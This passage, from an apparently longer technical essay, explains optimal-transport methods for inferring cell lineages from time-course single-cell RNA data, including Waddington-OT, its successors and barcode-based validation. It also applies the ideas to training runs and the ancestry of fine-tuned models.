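Now suppose that the two early cells each represent half of the tissue, but a quarter of the late cells are at position 1 and three quarters are at position 9. Balanced transport lets no mass appear or disappear, so the cell at 10 can supply only 0.5 of the 0.75 needed at position 9, and the cell at 0 must supply the other 0.25. The cell at 0 sends its remaining 0.25 to position 1. Half of its descendants therefore seem to have switched to the other fate.

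If the second cell had three times as many descendants as the first, no cell needs to switch. Growth factors of 1 and 3, scaled to a total of 2, give the early cells 0.5 and 1.5 units of descendants to distribute. The late proportions on the same scale are also 0.5 and 1.5, so each cell's descendants can all go to the position nearer to it. Equal growth, with half of the first cell's descendants switching, would also produce this late sample.

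### The objective and its three settings

Waddington-OT lets mass grow and shrink, but charges a penalty when the result departs from the expected growth. The Broad Institute, where the method originated, describes the objective in its tutorial for the software. In simplified notation, the program chooses the table π that minimises

Σ c(x, y) π(x, y) − ε H(π) + λ₁ KL(rows of π | expected descendants) + λ₂ KL(columns of π | late masses).

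In the first term, c(x, y) is the squared distance between early cell x and late cell y, after the program has compressed the gene counts into fewer dimensions. It repeats this compression for each pair of neighbouring time points. In the second term, H(π) = −Σ π log π is the entropy of the table, which is larger when mass is more spread out. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two sets of masses:

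KL(p | q) = Σ (p log(p/q) − p + q).

Waddington-OT's penalty on a transport plan is zero only when the amount sent from each early cell and the amount received by each late cell match their targets. If the early sample has n cells, the target for an early cell x is g(x)^Δt / n units of descendants, where g(x) is the cell's daily growth factor and Δt is the number of days between samples. The target for each late cell is an equal share of the total.

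The usual settings are ε = 0.05, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 50. The software divides all costs by their median first, so that the same settings have similar effects in different data sets.

The entropy strength ε controls how widely each cell's descendants spread. Suppose two early and two late cells are so close together that the two ways of pairing them differ in transport cost by only 0.1 per cell after rescaling. Without the entropy term, each early cell would send all its mass to one late cell. At ε = 0.05, about 12 percent goes to the other late cell, and at ε = 0.2, about 38 percent does. A larger ε therefore makes the cells appear less committed.

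When cells move only by random diffusion, theory determines ε. Lavenant and colleagues explain that in this case, transport with an entropy term recovers the probability distribution over the cells' paths between two snapshots. With squared distance as the cost and no rescaling, the correct value is ε = 2σ²Δt, where σ is the noise level in the equation for a single cell. Doubling the time between samples should therefore double ε. The default instead sets ε relative to the median cost, regardless of the noise level or the time between samples.

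**The row penalty λ₁** controls how closely each early cell's number of descendants must match the growth estimate. Suppose an analyst gives the two cells in the last example equal growth rates, although the second had three times as many descendants. Under the default settings, departing from the growth estimate adds less to the objective than moving mass across the long distance. Almost no mass crosses, and the row sums give the second cell about three times as many descendants as the first. At λ₁ = 3, about 27 percent of the first cell's descendants cross. As λ₁ grows without limit, this share approaches the 50 percent of balanced transport. The default settings therefore correct the mistaken growth rates here, but they would hide a real switch if the cells had grown equally and half of the first cell's descendants had switched.

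**The column penalty λ₂** controls how closely the mass arriving at each late cell must match the late sample. It is much larger than λ₁ because the late cells were measured, while the growth rates are estimated. In the software's example data, the mass received varies by less than 2 percent across late cells.

### Estimating growth from genes

The first estimate of growth comes from two gene signatures, sets of genes whose combined activity indicates a process. One signature marks proliferation and the other apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death. For the reprogramming data in the tutorial, the software converts a cell's proliferation score into a birth rate between 0.3 and 1.7 per day, using an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. It converts the apoptosis score into a death rate in the same range. The daily growth factor is then

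g = e^(birth rate − death rate).

The exponent is the net growth J in the population equation. It can range from −1.4 to 1.4 per day, so a cell can leave between about 0.25 and 4.1 descendants after one day. The biologists based these limits on their knowledge of how fast such cells divide, not on the RNA counts. If the user supplies no growth rates, the software starts with the same rate for every cell.

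The program then refines the growth rates. Because λ₁ lets the row sums differ from the input, the program uses the new row sums as better growth rates and computes a new transport table from them. The values usually settle after a few rounds.

These refinements can be large. One cell from day 7 in the example data starts with a daily growth factor of 1.27, which falls to 0.98 after one round and 0.77 after two, changing the estimate from growth to decline. Refinement may correct for a poor gene signature, but it uses the same assumption of short routes as the coupling, so agreement between the final growth rates and the final coupling does not confirm either.

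### Ancestors, descendants and fates

Each transport table covers one pair of neighbouring time points. To connect more distant times, the software multiplies the tables as matrices.

Suppose cell A on Monday has on average 1.5 descendants like cell C on Tuesday and 0.5 like cell D, while cell B has one descendant like D. By Wednesday, each cell like C leaves 0.8 muscle cells and 0.2 neurons, and each cell like D leaves two neurons. Cell A's expected descendants on Wednesday are then

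- muscle cells: 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2
- neurons: 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3.

Cell B leaves two neurons. Dividing a cell's descendants of each type by its total descendants gives its **fate probabilities**. Cell A has a 48 percent probability of the muscle fate and 52 percent of the neuron fate, and cell B is certain to become neurons.

Running the same multiplication backwards gives the ancestors. Of the 3.3 expected neurons, 1.3 come from A, so A accounts for about 39 percent of the neurons' ancestry and B for 61 percent. All the muscle cells come from A.

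A fate probability in this sense is a share of descendants, which can differ from the chance that a single line of descent reaches the fate. If we start at A and pick one daughter at random at each division, the line passes through C with probability 0.75 and then reaches muscle with probability 0.8, which gives a 60 percent chance overall. But only 48 percent of A's descendants are muscle cells, because cells like D multiply faster.

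Multiplying the tables requires the Markov assumption that a cell's future depends only on its present measured state. The calculation treats every cell like D the same way, whether it came from A or B. In the earlier example, where A and B both pass through state M, chaining would miss any hidden difference between the cells in M, so the two-day coupling could be wrong even if both one-day couplings were correct.

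Errors also accumulate across the tables. The reprogramming series has 39 time points, so connecting the first to the last takes 38 tables. If each step wrongly moved 1 percent of a lineage's remaining mass to other lineages and none returned, about 32 percent would have moved by the end.

### Reprogramming mouse cells

Schiebinger and colleagues applied the method to mouse fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) that they were turning into induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs), which can give rise to any tissue of the body. According to Bender, the team first sampled cells every 48 hours for 16 days and produced about 65,000 profiles. They then ran a second experiment, sampling every 12 hours for 18 days. Cang and Sun (2026), in *Gateway analysis reveals transient molecular programs at cell-fate transitions*, report more than 330,000 cells for the second experiment, but Bender gives a total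 of just over 315,000 for both.

The cells grew either in serum or in 2i, a condition in which two chemical inhibitors and a growth factor favour the stem cell state. Cang and Sun count about 166,000 cells in serum and 169,000 in 2i.

Waddington-OT indicated that the cells began to divide into two groups after a day and a half. One group gave rise to stroma-like supporting cells. The other changed from loose connective-tissue cells into tightly joined epithelial cells, and its descendants resembled stem cells, neurons and placental cells. Bender reports that these early fates were not fixed, because some cells later moved from one group to the other.

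The inferred ancestors of the successful cells also passed through a bottleneck. In Cang and Sun's summary, about 40 percent of cells at day 8.5 were on the path to becoming iPSCs. By days 10 to 11, the share had fallen to about 1 percent in serum and 10 percent in 2i.

These percentages depend on the growth estimates. A small group of cells can produce all the late stem cells only if it multiplies quickly; otherwise, other cells must contribute. An error of 0.2 per day in net growth, sustained from day 10.5 to day 18, changes the expected number of descendants about 4.5-fold and could change the inferred share of ancestors by a similar factor. A narrow bottleneck is therefore plausible, but its width is much less certain than you would expect from the number of cells in the study.

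Cang and Sun looked for the bottleneck without using the time labels. They scored each cell by whether its nearest neighbours included both iPSCs and cells of another type, and found 83 cells in serum and 85 in 2i at the boundary. In both conditions these cells were most common at day 10.5, and Waddington-OT gave them higher probabilities of becoming iPSCs than it gave other cells of the same day and origin. This supports the timing of the transition but is weaker evidence about descent, because both methods use similarity in gene activity within the same data.

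Schiebinger's team also tested two predictions in the laboratory. Waddington-OT had predicted that reprogramming would improve with the addition of either *Obox6*, which encodes a protein that regulates other genes, or GDF9, a signalling protein. Bender reports that both improved it. The inferred paths can therefore help researchers find useful genes. The experiments do not test whether particular early cells became particular late ones, since a gene can promote a fate even if the method has assigned many cells the wrong ancestors.

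### Predicting a missing time point

The software includes a test that needs no new experiment. The analyst removes the middle of three consecutive samples, for example day 17.5, and computes the coupling directly from day 17 to day 18. The program places a simulated cell halfway between each pair of linked cells, then compares the simulated population with the real cells from day 17.5. It measures the difference using the earth mover's distance, the average distance that mass must travel to turn one population into the other.

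Even a perfect prediction would not match a finite, noisy sample exactly, so the Broad Institute recommends using the distance between two separate batches from the middle time as a baseline. If the prediction is about as close to the real cells as the batches are to each other, the samples are frequent enough for the straight-line approximation. If it is much farther away, researchers can collect more samples in that interval. The test is stricter than the analysis because removing the middle sample doubles the gap, so a coupling over half a day can be good even if the test over a full day fails.

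In the first example, optimal transport links 0 to 1 and 10 to 9, so it predicts cells at 0.5 and 9.5 halfway through. If the cells actually crossed at constant speed, the real middle sample would have cells at 4.5 and 5.5. The earth mover's distance between the predicted and real samples would be 4, so the test would detect the error.

But the prediction can match the middle sample perfectly even when the coupling assigns every descendant to the wrong ancestor. Suppose the cells cross quickly before the middle sample, so that the cell that began at 0 is at 9.5 and the one that began at 10 is at 0.5. They then drift slowly to 9 and 1. The test misses the crossing because it compares only the distribution of cells at the middle time, which doesn't show where each cell came from. A failed test is also ambiguous, because the coupling may be right while the cells follow a curved path instead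 of a straight one.

Testing the coupling requires independent knowledge of which cells descend from which. Inherited DNA barcodes can supply it, and in a few animals biologists already know the embryo's family tree. *Single-cell transcriptomics reveals evolutionary reconfiguration of embryonic cell fate specification* (Massri, Berrio and colleagues, 2024) used optimal transport to reconstruct the cell lineages of the sea urchin *Lytechinus variegatus* from hourly samples, and compared the result with the known tree. The reconstruction had the right overall shape. For example, skeleton-building cells and future germ cells separated very early, and the gut, mouth and coelom (body cavity) shared an origin.

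However, the reconstruction contained several false links. It had no separate group for the four small cells that give rise to the skeleton and germ lineages, because at that stage RNA from the mother still dominates in every cell. The germ lineage was broken and seemed to receive a late contribution from the embryo's outer tissue. Massri and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of germ cells, which number eight in an embryo of more than 1,000 cells. If chance makes such a rare type more common in one sample than in the one before, a method that conserves mass may supply the difference from another lineage.

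Lavenant and colleagues describe a more general form of this problem. Waddington-OT fits each pair of neighbouring time points separately and joins the results, so the reconstructed path has to pass close to every sample, including its random errors. With few cells per time point, the path can be a poor estimate of the true one.

Biological processes can also violate the assumption that cells take short routes. Lange, Piran and colleagues note that linking cells by similar gene activity requires dense sampling and works only for simpler processes, in which similar cells are also closely related. Many studies have far fewer time points than the reprogramming series. For *Direct specification of lymphatic endothelium from mesenchymal progenitors* (2025), Lupu, Grainger and colleagues sampled mouse embryos at three stages, a day apart. Waddington-OT supported their inference that cells lining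 the lymphatic vessels can arise directly from early progenitors, without first becoming vein cells. With three stages, a researcher can hold out only the middle one, so the team's imaging and genetic tracing of cell descent are much stronger evidence than the coupling.

### Models with unknown ancestry

Within a single training run, optimal transport between checkpoints is unnecessary, because each neuron keeps the same index from one checkpoint to the next. It could also introduce errors. Suppose one neuron's incoming weight changes from 0 to 9 between two checkpoints while another's changes from 10 to 1. An analyst who ignored the indices and matched the neurons by optimal transport would wrongly conclude that 0 became 1 and 10 became 9.

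The method would make more sense for a collection of models whose ancestry is unknown. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on new data. Suppose an archive contains one group of models from January and another from June, with no record of which June models came from which January models. A briefly fine-tuned model's weights usually stay much closer to its parent's than to those of a model trained from a different random start, so the distance between two models' weights helps in inferring descent.

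But the growth problem would be severe. If three January models had 97, 3 and 0 descendants among 100 June models, balanced transport would still assign each January model a third of the June models, so about 64 of the 100 would have the wrong parent. Models also have no counterpart to the proliferation signature, because a model's weights don't indicate how many people will fine-tune it.

Setting λ₁ to zero removes the constraint on the number of descendants. If the entropy term is also removed, each June model is matched to the nearest January model, as in an ordinary nearest-neighbour search. This simpler search is probably better for models, because their weights lack the sampling noise that makes individual cells hard to match. An analyst would also need to set a maximum distance for assigning a parent, in case the true parent is missing from the archive.

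Both approaches have trouble with models that do not inherit their weights from a single parent. If a developer averages the weights of two models, the result has two parents. If a transport table divides the new model's mass equally between them, an analyst could not tell from the table whether the model has two parents or has one that is uncertain. If a developer trains a new network to imitate an older one's answers, the two may have unrelated weights, and the analyst would have to compare their outputs instead.

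## What do later transport methods add, and what do they assume?

Waddington-OT fits each pair of consecutive samples separately, starts from growth rates based on known genes, and favours the smallest changes in gene activity. Later methods change one or more of these choices. Each replaces an old assumption with a new one, because snapshots still do not determine the coupling between earlier and later cells.

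### Fitting all the samples at once

Suppose a rare cell type makes up 10 percent of a tissue throughout an experiment, but by chance it makes up 6, 15 and 9 percent of three small samples. Waddington-OT has to explain the rise and fall by movement or growth. Global Waddington-OT, the algorithm of Lavenant and colleagues, treats each sample as a noisy measurement instead. It looks for the law on paths R that minimises

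λσ² H(R | W) + Σ misfit(R at time tᵢ, sample i),

where W is pure random motion with noise level σ, and H is relative entropy. The first term limits how much steering the cells need, and the second keeps the reconstruction close to the data. A very small λ gives nearly the same result as joining pairwise fits, while a very large one smooths away real changes. The problem is convex and has a single solution, so the answer doesn't depend on where the computer starts its search.

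The definition of misfit matters when samples are small. Lavenant and colleagues simulated a process with two stable states and sampled one cell at each of 50 times. When the misfit compared only the amounts at each exact point, the reconstruction detoured through every sampled cell. When the misfit instead measured the distance between reconstruction and data, the reconstruction wrongly placed cells midway between the two states. The final method combines both measures.

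By default, the reconstruction uses only cell states observed in the experiment, though a state observed at one time point can be used to reconstruct the population at another. The convergence proof does not cover this simplification. The user must also supply the noise level and growth rates.

### One snapshot of a tissue at equilibrium

StationaryOT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, needs only one snapshot, but it assumes the tissue keeps the same mix of cells over time. It splits a short interval into two steps. Cells first divide and die without changing state, and then change state so that the population returns to its original mix.

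For example, suppose stem cells, intermediate cells and mature cells make up 20, 30 and 50 percent of a tissue and express one gene at levels 0, 1 and 2. Division raises the stem cells to 30 percent, and death lowers the mature cells to 40 percent. Moving 10 percent of the tissue from 0 to 2 would restore the original mix, and the squared distance, weighted by the share moved, would be 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Moving 10 percent from 0 to 1 and another 10 percent from 1 to 2 would also restore it, with a total of only 0.2. The method minimizes this total, so it infers gradual maturation. Applying the resulting transition probabilities repeatedly gives each cell's likely fate.

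The inferred direction of development comes from the growth rates, which the user supplies. If the user entered rates that made mature cells multiply and stem cells die, the method would infer from the same snapshot that mature cells turn into stem cells. The user also supplies the noise level, and the drift must follow a landscape unless other data, such as RNA velocity, provide a direction.

### Schrödinger bridges and their reference process

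Both methods above rely on a **Schrödinger bridge**. An analyst first chooses a reference process, which describes how cells are assumed to move before the later sample is taken into account. Among the probability distributions over paths that match the observed distribution of cells at each sampled time, the bridge is the one closest to this process.

Suppose half of Monday's cells are in state A and half in B, and half of Wednesday's are in C and half in D. The reference process sends 80 percent of A cells and 60 percent of B cells to C, which would put 70 percent of Wednesday's cells in C instead of the observed 50 percent. The algorithm alternately rescales the rows and columns of the transition table until it matches both days' observed proportions. In the resulting table, 62 percent of A cells and 38 percent of B cells go to C. To fill in the time between snapshots, the algorithm then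 draws paths from the reference process that have the required endpoints.

Most methods use diffusion as the reference process, which assumes that gene activity changes through many small random steps. Real genes, however, often produce RNA in short bursts separated by long pauses. *Cell trajectory inference based on schrödinger problem and a mechanistic model* (Fournié, Ventre and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of reference on simulated cells whose true pairing was known. With one gene and 40 cells, the diffusion reference gave the coupling furthest from the truth, and an exact model of bursts gave the closest. The test favoured the burst model because the same model had generated the cells, but it still shows that changing only the reference process can change the coupling inferred from the same two snapshots.

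The nn-APPEX method of Guan and colleagues learns the reference process from the data. It repeats three steps:

1. Use the current drift and noise to build a Schrödinger bridge through all the snapshots.
2. Train a neural network to find the landscape whose slope best explains the steps along the inferred paths.
3. Subtract that drift from each step and estimate the noise from what remains.

If the remaining steps in one dimension have a mean square of 0.02 over intervals of 0.1 days, the estimate of σ² is 0.2 per day. The new drift and noise then define the next reference process. Guan and colleagues found that this corrected the false valleys that a wrong fixed noise level can create. But the method assumes one constant noise level in every direction, a landscape that does not change with time, and no cell division or death.

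### Dynamics learned by a neural network

A coupling links only the sampled cells. TrajectoryNet, introduced in 2020, instead trains a neural network to give a velocity for any cell state and time, adjusting the network until simulated cells that follow these velocities match the later samples. The method also penalises unnecessary movement, which favours flows without circulation.

*Generative modeling of single-cell time series with PRESCIENT* (Yeo, Saksena and Gifford, 2021) uses a neural network to compute the height of a landscape. Simulated cells roll downhill with added noise, and each starting cell is weighted by its expected number of descendants. Researchers can also change a gene's activity in a simulated cell and see where the cell goes. Raising the activity of four genes involved in making neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, increased the share of simulated cells that became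 neutrophils.

They tested the method on mouse blood cells sampled on days 2, 4 and 6, using inherited DNA barcodes to identify clones. For 335 test cells, they compared the predicted balance between two types of white blood cell, neutrophils and monocytes, with the balance in each cell's clone.

| Method | Source of growth rates | Correlation with clone's fate |
|---|---|---|
| Waddington-OT | Barcodes | 0.150 |
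| PRESCIENT | None | 0.196 |
| PRESCIENT | Barcodes | 0.347 |
| PRESCIENT | Gene activity | 0.399 |
| Estimated ceiling, from withheld clone data | Not applicable | 0.487 |

Growth estimates made a larger difference than replacing Waddington-OT with a neural network. FateID, which classifies cells without using transport, scored 0.225, above PRESCIENT without growth estimates. Growth rates estimated from gene activity gave slightly better predictions than those from barcodes, although the two had a correlation of only 0.207. More accurate growth rates therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

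### Flow matching

TrajectoryNet and PRESCIENT have to simulate cells again and again during training, which is slow. **Flow matching** avoids this by starting with a coupling:

1. Draw a linked pair, an early cell x and a late cell y.
2. Choose a random time t between 0 and 1, and find the point z = (1 − t)x + ty on the line between them.
3. Train the network to output the velocity y − x when given z and t.

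After many repetitions, the network has learned the average velocity of the lines passing through each point. A researcher can then start from any early cell and follow the velocities. SF2M, a stochastic version, replaces the straight line with a random path between the two endpoints, which lets it learn a Schrödinger bridge.

Averaging velocities can change the coupling, which pairs starting cells with final cells. If one group of cells moves from near 0 to near 2 while an equally large group moves from near 2 to near 0, they meet at 1 with velocities of +2 and −2, which average to zero. In the learned flow, the groups slow down, turn around and return to where they started. The distribution of cells at every moment is the same as if the groups had crossed, but every cell ends in the wrong place. Optimal transport with squared distance never produces such crossings, but a coupling based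 on barcodes can.

### Learning movement and growth together

Ordinary flow matching doesn't allow for growth. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 learn a growth rate g as well as a velocity v. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao Reconstruction of Discrete Space Population Dynamics*, describe the most common objective, which minimises

∫∫ (|v|² + δ²g²) ρ dx dt.

The user chooses δ, which sets the price of growth relative to movement. If the analyst sees one unit of cells at x and later one unit at y, the cheapest explanation costs

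4δ² [2 − 2 cos(|x − y| / 2δ)]

as long as the distance is less than πδ. Beyond that distance, the method moves nothing. The cells at x die while new ones grow at y.

If the distance is 3 and δ = 10, the cells travel to y and their number never falls below 99 percent of the original. With δ = 1, they still travel, but the population shrinks to about 54 percent of the original halfway through and then grows back. With δ = 0.9, no cell moves, and each end has a quarter of the original number halfway through. All three histories fit both snapshots perfectly.

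*WFR-MFM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to give the average velocity and growth over a whole interval, so the network can move a cell in one step. This makes predictions orders of magnitude faster but doesn't help to choose δ.

### Adding momentum

In most of these models, two cells with the same RNA counts at the same time have the same average velocity. *TracingFlow* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each cell a position and a velocity, and minimises acceleration instead of speed. The two groups in the crossing example can then pass through the same point and continue in opposite directions.

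Sequencing does not measure these velocities, so the method first sets them to zero. It computes a coupling, draws the smoothest curves through the linked cells, and gives each cell the average velocity of the curves that pass through it. It then repeats the process. If two groups of cells with different histories share one measured state, this averaging can erase the difference the method was meant to capture. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that minimising acceleration has no clear physical interpretation.

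### Adding biological knowledge to the cost

Two other methods from 2026 keep the transport framework but penalize different changes. CellBRIDGE (Ruhrberg Estévez, Huynh and colleagues, 2026, *Cellbridge*) uses signals between cells. A sending cell makes a molecule called a ligand, which acts on a matching receptor in another cell. The method scores each possible signal by multiplying the sender's ligand activity by the receiver's receptor activity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It then penalizes links between cells more if they change the pattern of signals. This assumes that signalling changes slowly, and the method brought no benefit for mouse embryos sampled six days apart.

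PACE, by Yu and colleagues, assumes that if nearby cells form a thin sheet, cells develop along it. The method penalizes squared distance off the sheet 1 + α times as heavily as squared distance along it. With α = 9, a step of length 1 off the sheet has the same penalty as a step of about 3.2 along it. The method alternates between finding low-penalty paths and recomputing the coupling from their penalties. But variation within the sheet can also come from the cell cycle or differences between batches, so low-penalty paths don't necessarily follow development.

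Biologists often use these ideas through general toolkits such as moscot and CellRank 2. Moscot applies optimal transport to cells measured at different times, in different positions in a tissue, or with several kinds of measurement. CellRank 2 starts from a table of transition probabilities, which may come from transport, RNA velocity or pseudotime. It treats the transitions as a memoryless random process and computes where each cell is likely to end up. If at each step a cell stays in its current state with probability 0.5, becomes muscle with probability 0.3 and becomes a neuron with probability 0.2, its chance of eventually becoming muscle is 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent. Errors in the table carry over to the predicted fates.

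### How much more accurate are they?

Papers on new methods usually report the error in reconstructing a withheld sample, a kind of test that the Waddington-OT software also includes. Yu and colleagues report that PACE reduced this error by an average of 23.7 percent relative to the strongest competitor across nine experiments. The gain varied with how they represented the cells. On human cells being reprogrammed into stem cells, PACE's average transport distance to the withheld samples was 26 percent lower than the best competitor's in two dimensions, 0.6 percent lower in ten and 8 percent lower in fifty. The two-dimensional test used fewer withheld days than the others.

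For CellBRIDGE, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues compared flow matching with and without signalling in the coupling. When the coupling used signalling alone, the error fell from 2.392 to 2.362 in mouse visual cortex and from 3.696 to 3.639 in immune cells, but rose from 1.993 to 2.057 in a lung tumour. Giving signalling and gene activity equal weight reduced the error slightly in all three. Randomly shuffling the signals made the reconstructions worse, so the signals contain useful information.

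TracingFlow improved the fit to training samples much more than to withheld ones. On one set of cells described by 100 numbers each, its error on the training samples was about 20 percent below the next best method's. On withheld samples of maturing stem cells, its error was 4.50, compared with 4.56 for SF2M, a difference smaller than the reported variation of about 0.10 in each figure.

Like Waddington-OT, a later method can fit a withheld sample perfectly and still link the wrong cells. Yu and colleagues state that their scores measure recovery of the missing marginal, not of cell identities. They also found that PACE's directions agreed with RNA velocity better than its competitors' did, but the RNA velocity directions are also estimates.

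Results are weaker in tests that include ancestry. Sun and colleagues scored methods on mouse blood data using a distance that takes barcodes into account, where lower is better. TracingFlow scored 16.6 without barcodes and 14.0 with them, while ordinary flow matching with barcodes scored 15.0. Momentum alone therefore did not recover the lineages. Some improvement from supplying barcodes was to be expected, because the score partly measures consistency with them.

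### Would the assumptions hold for training runs?

An ensemble of training runs is a population, so a researcher could apply any of these methods to its marginals. The table shows which assumptions would hold if each run were treated as a cell and its weights as the cell's state.

| Assumption | Example of a method that makes it | Does it hold for training runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement follows a slope | PRESCIENT | Yes for plain gradient descent, generally not for Adam |
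| The landscape stays fixed | nn-APPEX | Not if the learning rate changes |
| Noise is equal everywhere and in all directions | nn-APPEX | No |
| The recorded state determines what happens next, apart from chance | Global Waddington-OT | Only if it includes any optimizer state |
| The population is at equilibrium | StationaryOT | Not while the networks are still learning |
| Members can multiply or die | Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao methods | No, unless researchers copy or drop runs |

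Adam breaks the first assumption because it scales each weight's step separately, so its average movement need not follow the slope of any landscape. Its running mean of past gradients also acts like momentum. TracingFlow comes closer to modeling this momentum because it combines position and velocity, but it assumes paths with the least acceleration, and Adam does not minimize acceleration.

Advancing the clock by the learning rate η at each step can partly correct for changes in η. With this clock, plain gradient descent always moves by the average slope per unit of time, but the variance of its noise per unit of time is still proportional to η.

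Uneven noise is a more serious problem. Gradients vary more between batches for some weights than for others, and this variation shrinks as a network comes to fit all its examples. Even if the loss were flat, runs moving at random would tend to accumulate in a region with less noise, because they would leave it more slowly. A method that assumes constant noise would wrongly identify this region as a valley in the loss.

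Because each run's checkpoints are normally labelled, researchers can skip the first step of nn-APPEX, which infers the paths, and estimate drift and noise from the real movements between checkpoints. They can also let the noise differ between weights and between stages of training, although ten runs would allow only rough estimates.

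## How can an inferred fate be checked against real descent?

Biologists check whether a transport method has linked cells to their true ancestors by writing a label into a cell's DNA, so that all its descendants inherit the label. Machine learning researchers can check more directly by copying a checkpoint and training the copies separately.

### Barcodes that cells inherit

In **DNA barcoding**, researchers insert a short random DNA sequence into each cell's genome, usually with a virus. Both daughter cells inherit this barcode when a cell divides, so cells with the same barcode belong to the same clone. If the cells also transcribe the barcode into RNA, sequencing can identify each cell's clone and measure its gene activity at the same time.

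A fixed barcode shows which clone a cell belongs to, but not how the cells within a clone are related. *LineageOT is a unified framework for lineage tracing and trajectory inference* (Forrow and Schiebinger, 2021) describes newer methods in which the gene-editing system CRISPR-Cas9 keeps altering the barcode as cells divide. Cells that share more alterations have a more recent common ancestor, so researchers can reconstruct a family tree. The tree lacks the ancestors' gene activity, because nobody measured those cells.

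Because sequencing destroys each cell, researchers let a labelled cell divide for a while, sequence some of its descendants early, and leave the others to develop. The early cells stand in for the ancestors of the late ones. This works well for blood cells, which grow in suspension and are easy to split between dishes. Forrow and Schiebinger point out that separating cells that grow attached would disturb their development.

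### Sister cells in separate wells

Caleb Weinreb, Allon Klein and colleagues used this design in *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation*, published in *Science* in 2020. They barcoded mouse blood progenitors and let them divide for two days. They sequenced about half of the cells, returned the rest to culture, and sampled again on days 4 and 6. In a parallel experiment, they transplanted the remaining cells into mice and later recovered their descendants. The culture experiment produced 130,887 profiles, and biologists still use its clones to test new methods, including *MultistageOT* in 2025.

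The team first trained several machine learning models to predict a clone's fate from the gene activity of its day 2 cells. They also split clones between separate wells, or separate mice, and compared the fates of the two halves. Members of a clone, loosely called sisters, tended to share a fate even when they grew separately. A cell's fate was easier to predict from its sister's fate than from gene activity on day 2.

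An example shows why this suggests a hidden difference. Suppose all the progenitors have identical gene activity, but those in half of the clones have a 90 percent chance of producing neutrophils and those in the other half have a 90 percent chance of producing monocytes. Predictions from gene activity would be right half the time. Two sisters would share a fate with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent, so a sister's fate would be a much better predictor. If each cell's fate were instead independent, with even odds, sisters would match only half the time.

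The sisters grew in separate wells, so continuing to share the same surroundings can't alone explain why their fates agreed. They must have inherited something that influenced their fate and that the gene activity measurements missed. It could be how the DNA was packed, the amount of a protein, or RNA that sequencing didn't detect. *Single cell lineage capture across genomic modalities* describes barcodes that work with several kinds of single-cell measurement, which could help researchers find where such differences lie.

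The 2020 study also found that monocytes can arise by two routes, one closer to neutrophils and the other closer to dendritic cells, another type of immune cell. Converging routes like these are hard to reconstruct with any method that infers ancestry from similarity.

### Adding barcodes to transport

LineageOT, the method of Forrow and Schiebinger, addresses this problem by changing what optimal transport matches. It assumes that closely related cells have similar ancestors, whereas Waddington-OT assumes this of cells with similar states. LineageOT first uses the family tree to estimate the state of each late cell's ancestor at the earlier time, then uses optimal transport to match these estimates to the early cells.

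The first step treats change as pure diffusion, so the uncertainty about a cell's earlier state grows in proportion to the time separating it from the measurement. Suppose researchers barcode cells on day 0 and sample them on days 2 and 6. Two day 6 cells from one clone express a gene at levels 5 and 11, and their common ancestor lived on day 0. The first cell's own measurement is four days from its day 2 ancestor. The second cell's measurement is eight days away, two back to the common ancestor and six forward. The first cell's measurement therefore gets twice the weight:

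(2 × 5 + 11)/3 = 7.

If the day 2 sample contains cells at 0 and 10, the late cell at 5 is equally close to both, but its estimated ancestor is closer to 10.

Forrow and Schiebinger compared LineageOT with Waddington-OT on embryos of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose cell family tree is completely known. They used 5,123 cells with fully specified positions in the tree, grouped them into six time points, and gave both methods the true growth rates. LineageOT predicted the states of ancestors and descendants more accurately at all reasonable settings of the entropy term. Because other researchers had assigned the cells to the tree partly by gene activity, the test probably understated the benefit of independent barcodes.

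In simulations, barcodes made almost no difference when one group of cells simply split into two. They greatly improved the inferred ancestry when two groups converged on one state, where sampling more often would not have been enough. In another simulation, the cells followed curved paths and ended up closer to other early cells than to their own ancestors. Waddington-OT linked whole groups to the wrong ancestors, and LineageOT corrected this, although more frequent sampling could have done so too.

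LineageOT uses barcodes only to relate cells within the later sample, so it ignores clones that appear in both samples. CoSpar, published in 2022, can use them. It estimates a table T. For an early cell in state i, T_ij is the share of its descendants that later occupy state j. CoSpar assumes that each early cell can reach only a few later states and that similar cells have similar fates. It starts with equal links between the early and late members of each clone, then repeatedly averages the links of similar cells, removes the weakest links, and discards any between different clones.

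For example, suppose a clone contains one early cell, three late neutrophils and one late monocyte. CoSpar initially gives the early cell a 75 percent probability of becoming a neutrophil and a 25 percent probability of becoming a monocyte. If similar early cells in other clones produced only neutrophils, CoSpar lowers the monocyte probability, possibly to zero. This change is an improvement if the monocyte came from an unrelated cell that happened to receive the same barcode, but an error if the clone really produced both types.

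On the 2020 blood data, CoSpar's predictions from gene activity alone had a correlation of 0.69 with the clones' balance between neutrophils and monocytes, close to the ceiling of 0.72 set by the limited clone data. But this result depended heavily on how the analyst measured distance between cells. When CoSpar also used barcodes from day 6, the correlation was 0.68 and the choice of distance hardly mattered. In the earlier test by Yeo and colleagues, most methods fell much further below their ceiling. A poor forecast can therefore result from a poor method as well as from missing information. In the 2020 comparison with sister cells, too, a better model might have extracted more from the same counts.

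### What clones leave out

In clone data, researchers compare an early cell with descendants of its sister, not with its own descendants. By day 2, the early cell and the late cell's ancestor may be several divisions apart and may already differ. If they do, a correct prediction for the early cell will look wrong when researchers compare it with the late one. Clone data can therefore understate a method's accuracy, so researchers need to estimate the highest achievable score before they judge the method's own.

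Some cells also have no detectable barcode. *Unraveling Tumor Heterogeneity by Using DNA Barcoding Technologies* notes that labelling follows Poisson statistics, so even when cells receive an average of one barcode each, about 37 percent receive none. Sequencing also misses the barcode in some labelled cells. Inserting artificial barcodes can harm cells too. *Single‐Cell Mitochondrial Lineage Tracing Decodes Fate Decision and Spatial Clonal Architecture* avoids this by using natural mutations in the DNA of mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures, as barcodes.

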